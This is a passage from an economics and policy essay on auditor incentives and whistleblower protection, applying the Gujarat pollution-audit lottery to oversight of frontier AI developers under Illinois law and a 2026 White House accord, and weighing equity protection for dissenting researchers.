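The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is mainly evidence about dishonesty. Auditors who worked under both the old and new systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so they probably knew that many of their other readings were wrong. Moore's agents, by contrast, seem to have believed their biased valuations, and paying them a flat fee didn't remove the bias. But they still represented a buyer or seller, whereas an auditor assigned by lottery has no client in that sense. Repeat measurements could also catch honest mistakes, provided that the second team had no stake in the answer.

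### Protecting dissent before it is needed

An outside auditor can't find everything, so organisations also depend on employees who speak up. In Bénabou's model, people who would have wanted to protect a dissenter before the bad news arrived want to silence her afterwards. If a company waits until the engineer has found the burnt batteries, its managers will decide how to treat her when they least want to hear from her. A promise they can withdraw at that point does little to protect her. She needs a promise that a court will enforce before she reads the file, because her stake in the outcome can affect her judgement from the first page.

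*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that were exposed by someone outside management. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards probably explain some of that gap, but health care differs from other industries in many ways.

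Protecting whistleblowers can also encourage false reports. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment. When employees could get protection simply by saying they believed they had seen wrongdoing, they made more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. Requiring some factual basis for a report reduced these problems.

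Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, protects whistleblowers. The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these larger developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and send their directors a quarterly summary. These duties begin in January 2027, a year before the Act's audit requirements. California lets employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

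The main whistleblower protection in Illinois's frontier AI law covers employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents, who can report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A capabilities researcher who comes to think her whole field should slow down may not be responsible for such risks, and has no particular violation to report. The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who report violations in good faith (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), but that wouldn't help her either.

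### Who audits the AI companies?

By late 2026 AI companies had accepted, or faced, three kinds of outside examination. The table compares them with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | A lottery | A central fund | The regulator |
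| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | The company | No law settles it | No law settles it |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | A committee of the company's board |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The company | State officials and the public, with redactions |

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded outside evaluators. These evaluators could see problems as they arise, while an annual auditor sees only what is left in the files. But the companies volunteered, so they decide whom to admit and can change their minds. Evaluators need not take payment from the companies they evaluate. METR, for example, has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes one reason to please a company, but evaluators who need to be invited back still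 have a reason to please it.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the committee receives the external auditor's findings. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and no agency supervises it (National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*). It also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*).

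Some of the accord's critics are auditors. Desai (2026), whose firm sells assessments of this kind, warns in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that firms that do the work properly need rules to stop those that don't from undercutting them. Both writers would benefit from stricter rules, but the problem they describe is real. If companies can choose their auditors freely and nobody checks the results, a quick and lenient auditor will attract more business than a careful one.

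Illinois comes closer to the new system in Gujarat. From 1 January 2028, large AI developers must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they have complied with the law. Latham & Watkins explain that the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor must be able to see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the developer must also send the redacted report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says these officials get a copy only on request. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat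 offence.

A rule against paying for a good result doesn't stop an auditor from hoping to be rehired. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each annual audit of a developer, which rehires it 90% of the time after a lenient report and 40% of the time after a harsh one. If the auditor is always lenient, it can expect nine more audits. If it writes one harsh report now and is lenient from then on, it can expect 0.4 × (1 + 9) = 4. By writing the harsh report, it loses five expected audits, or $1 million in profit. Assigning auditors by lottery would remove this loss, because the report would not affect who gets the next audit.

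The small number of developers makes this worse, because an auditor that loses one as a client can't easily replace it. But Latham & Watkins expect few firms to combine knowledge of AI safety with experience of auditing, so the qualified ones may be able to risk annoying a client. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, thought specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry group TechNet complained that, without national standards, private auditors would make highly subjective judgements.

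TechNet's objection also applies to an auditor chosen by lottery. In Gujarat the regulator set the pollution limits, and a second team could measure the same chimney again. The Illinois auditor, by contrast, mainly checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Companies can also weaken a framework later, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, although in Illinois they must publish a justification.

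Illinois could adopt more of the Gujarat design without creating a new kind of tax, because it can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. It could collect the auditors' pay in the same way, draw an auditor for each developer from a list of qualified firms, and have another firm repeat some of the tests. Developers would object to showing their secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, but the law already allows them to insist on confidentiality and to keep documents on their own premises.

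### Would it help to protect employees' shares?

Researchers would still have a reason to hope that an auditor chosen by lottery finds nothing. Companies could weaken that reason by protecting employees' shares when an employee speaks out or the company slows down.

The easiest step is to avoid punishing criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

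A company could also let shares keep vesting for someone who resigns or loses her job after raising a serious concern. The Anthropic researcher who stood to lose $4.4 million by resigning after a year would then keep all of it. But someone who already planned to leave could raise a concern first to keep her shares, so the company would need an outsider to check that the concern had some basis.

Protection against a fall in the share price is more expensive. Covering a 30% loss on Anthropic's $48 billion of unvested share options alone would cost at least $14 billion. Other shareholders would bear that cost and so have more reason to oppose the slowdown. If the company paid compensation and the price later recovered, employees could profit from the slowdown, which would give them a reason to exaggerate the danger.

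Either kind of protection should make it easier to speak honestly, but it is less certain to change what researchers believe. It would do nothing about a non-financial stake like Bengio's, which many of his colleagues share if Carpenter is right about self-image. The promise of protection would also have to come early, ideally when researchers join, because someone who has spent five years explaining why the risk is small may have come to believe it.

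A company could find out by introducing the protection in stages and choosing at random which teams get it first. It could have an outside group ask everyone, in confidence, how dangerous they think the next model is, and compare the answers with what they say in meetings. If the protected teams became more outspoken but their confidential answers stayed the same, fear of losing money had been keeping them quiet. If their confidential estimates of the danger also rose, their shares had probably been affecting what they believed.
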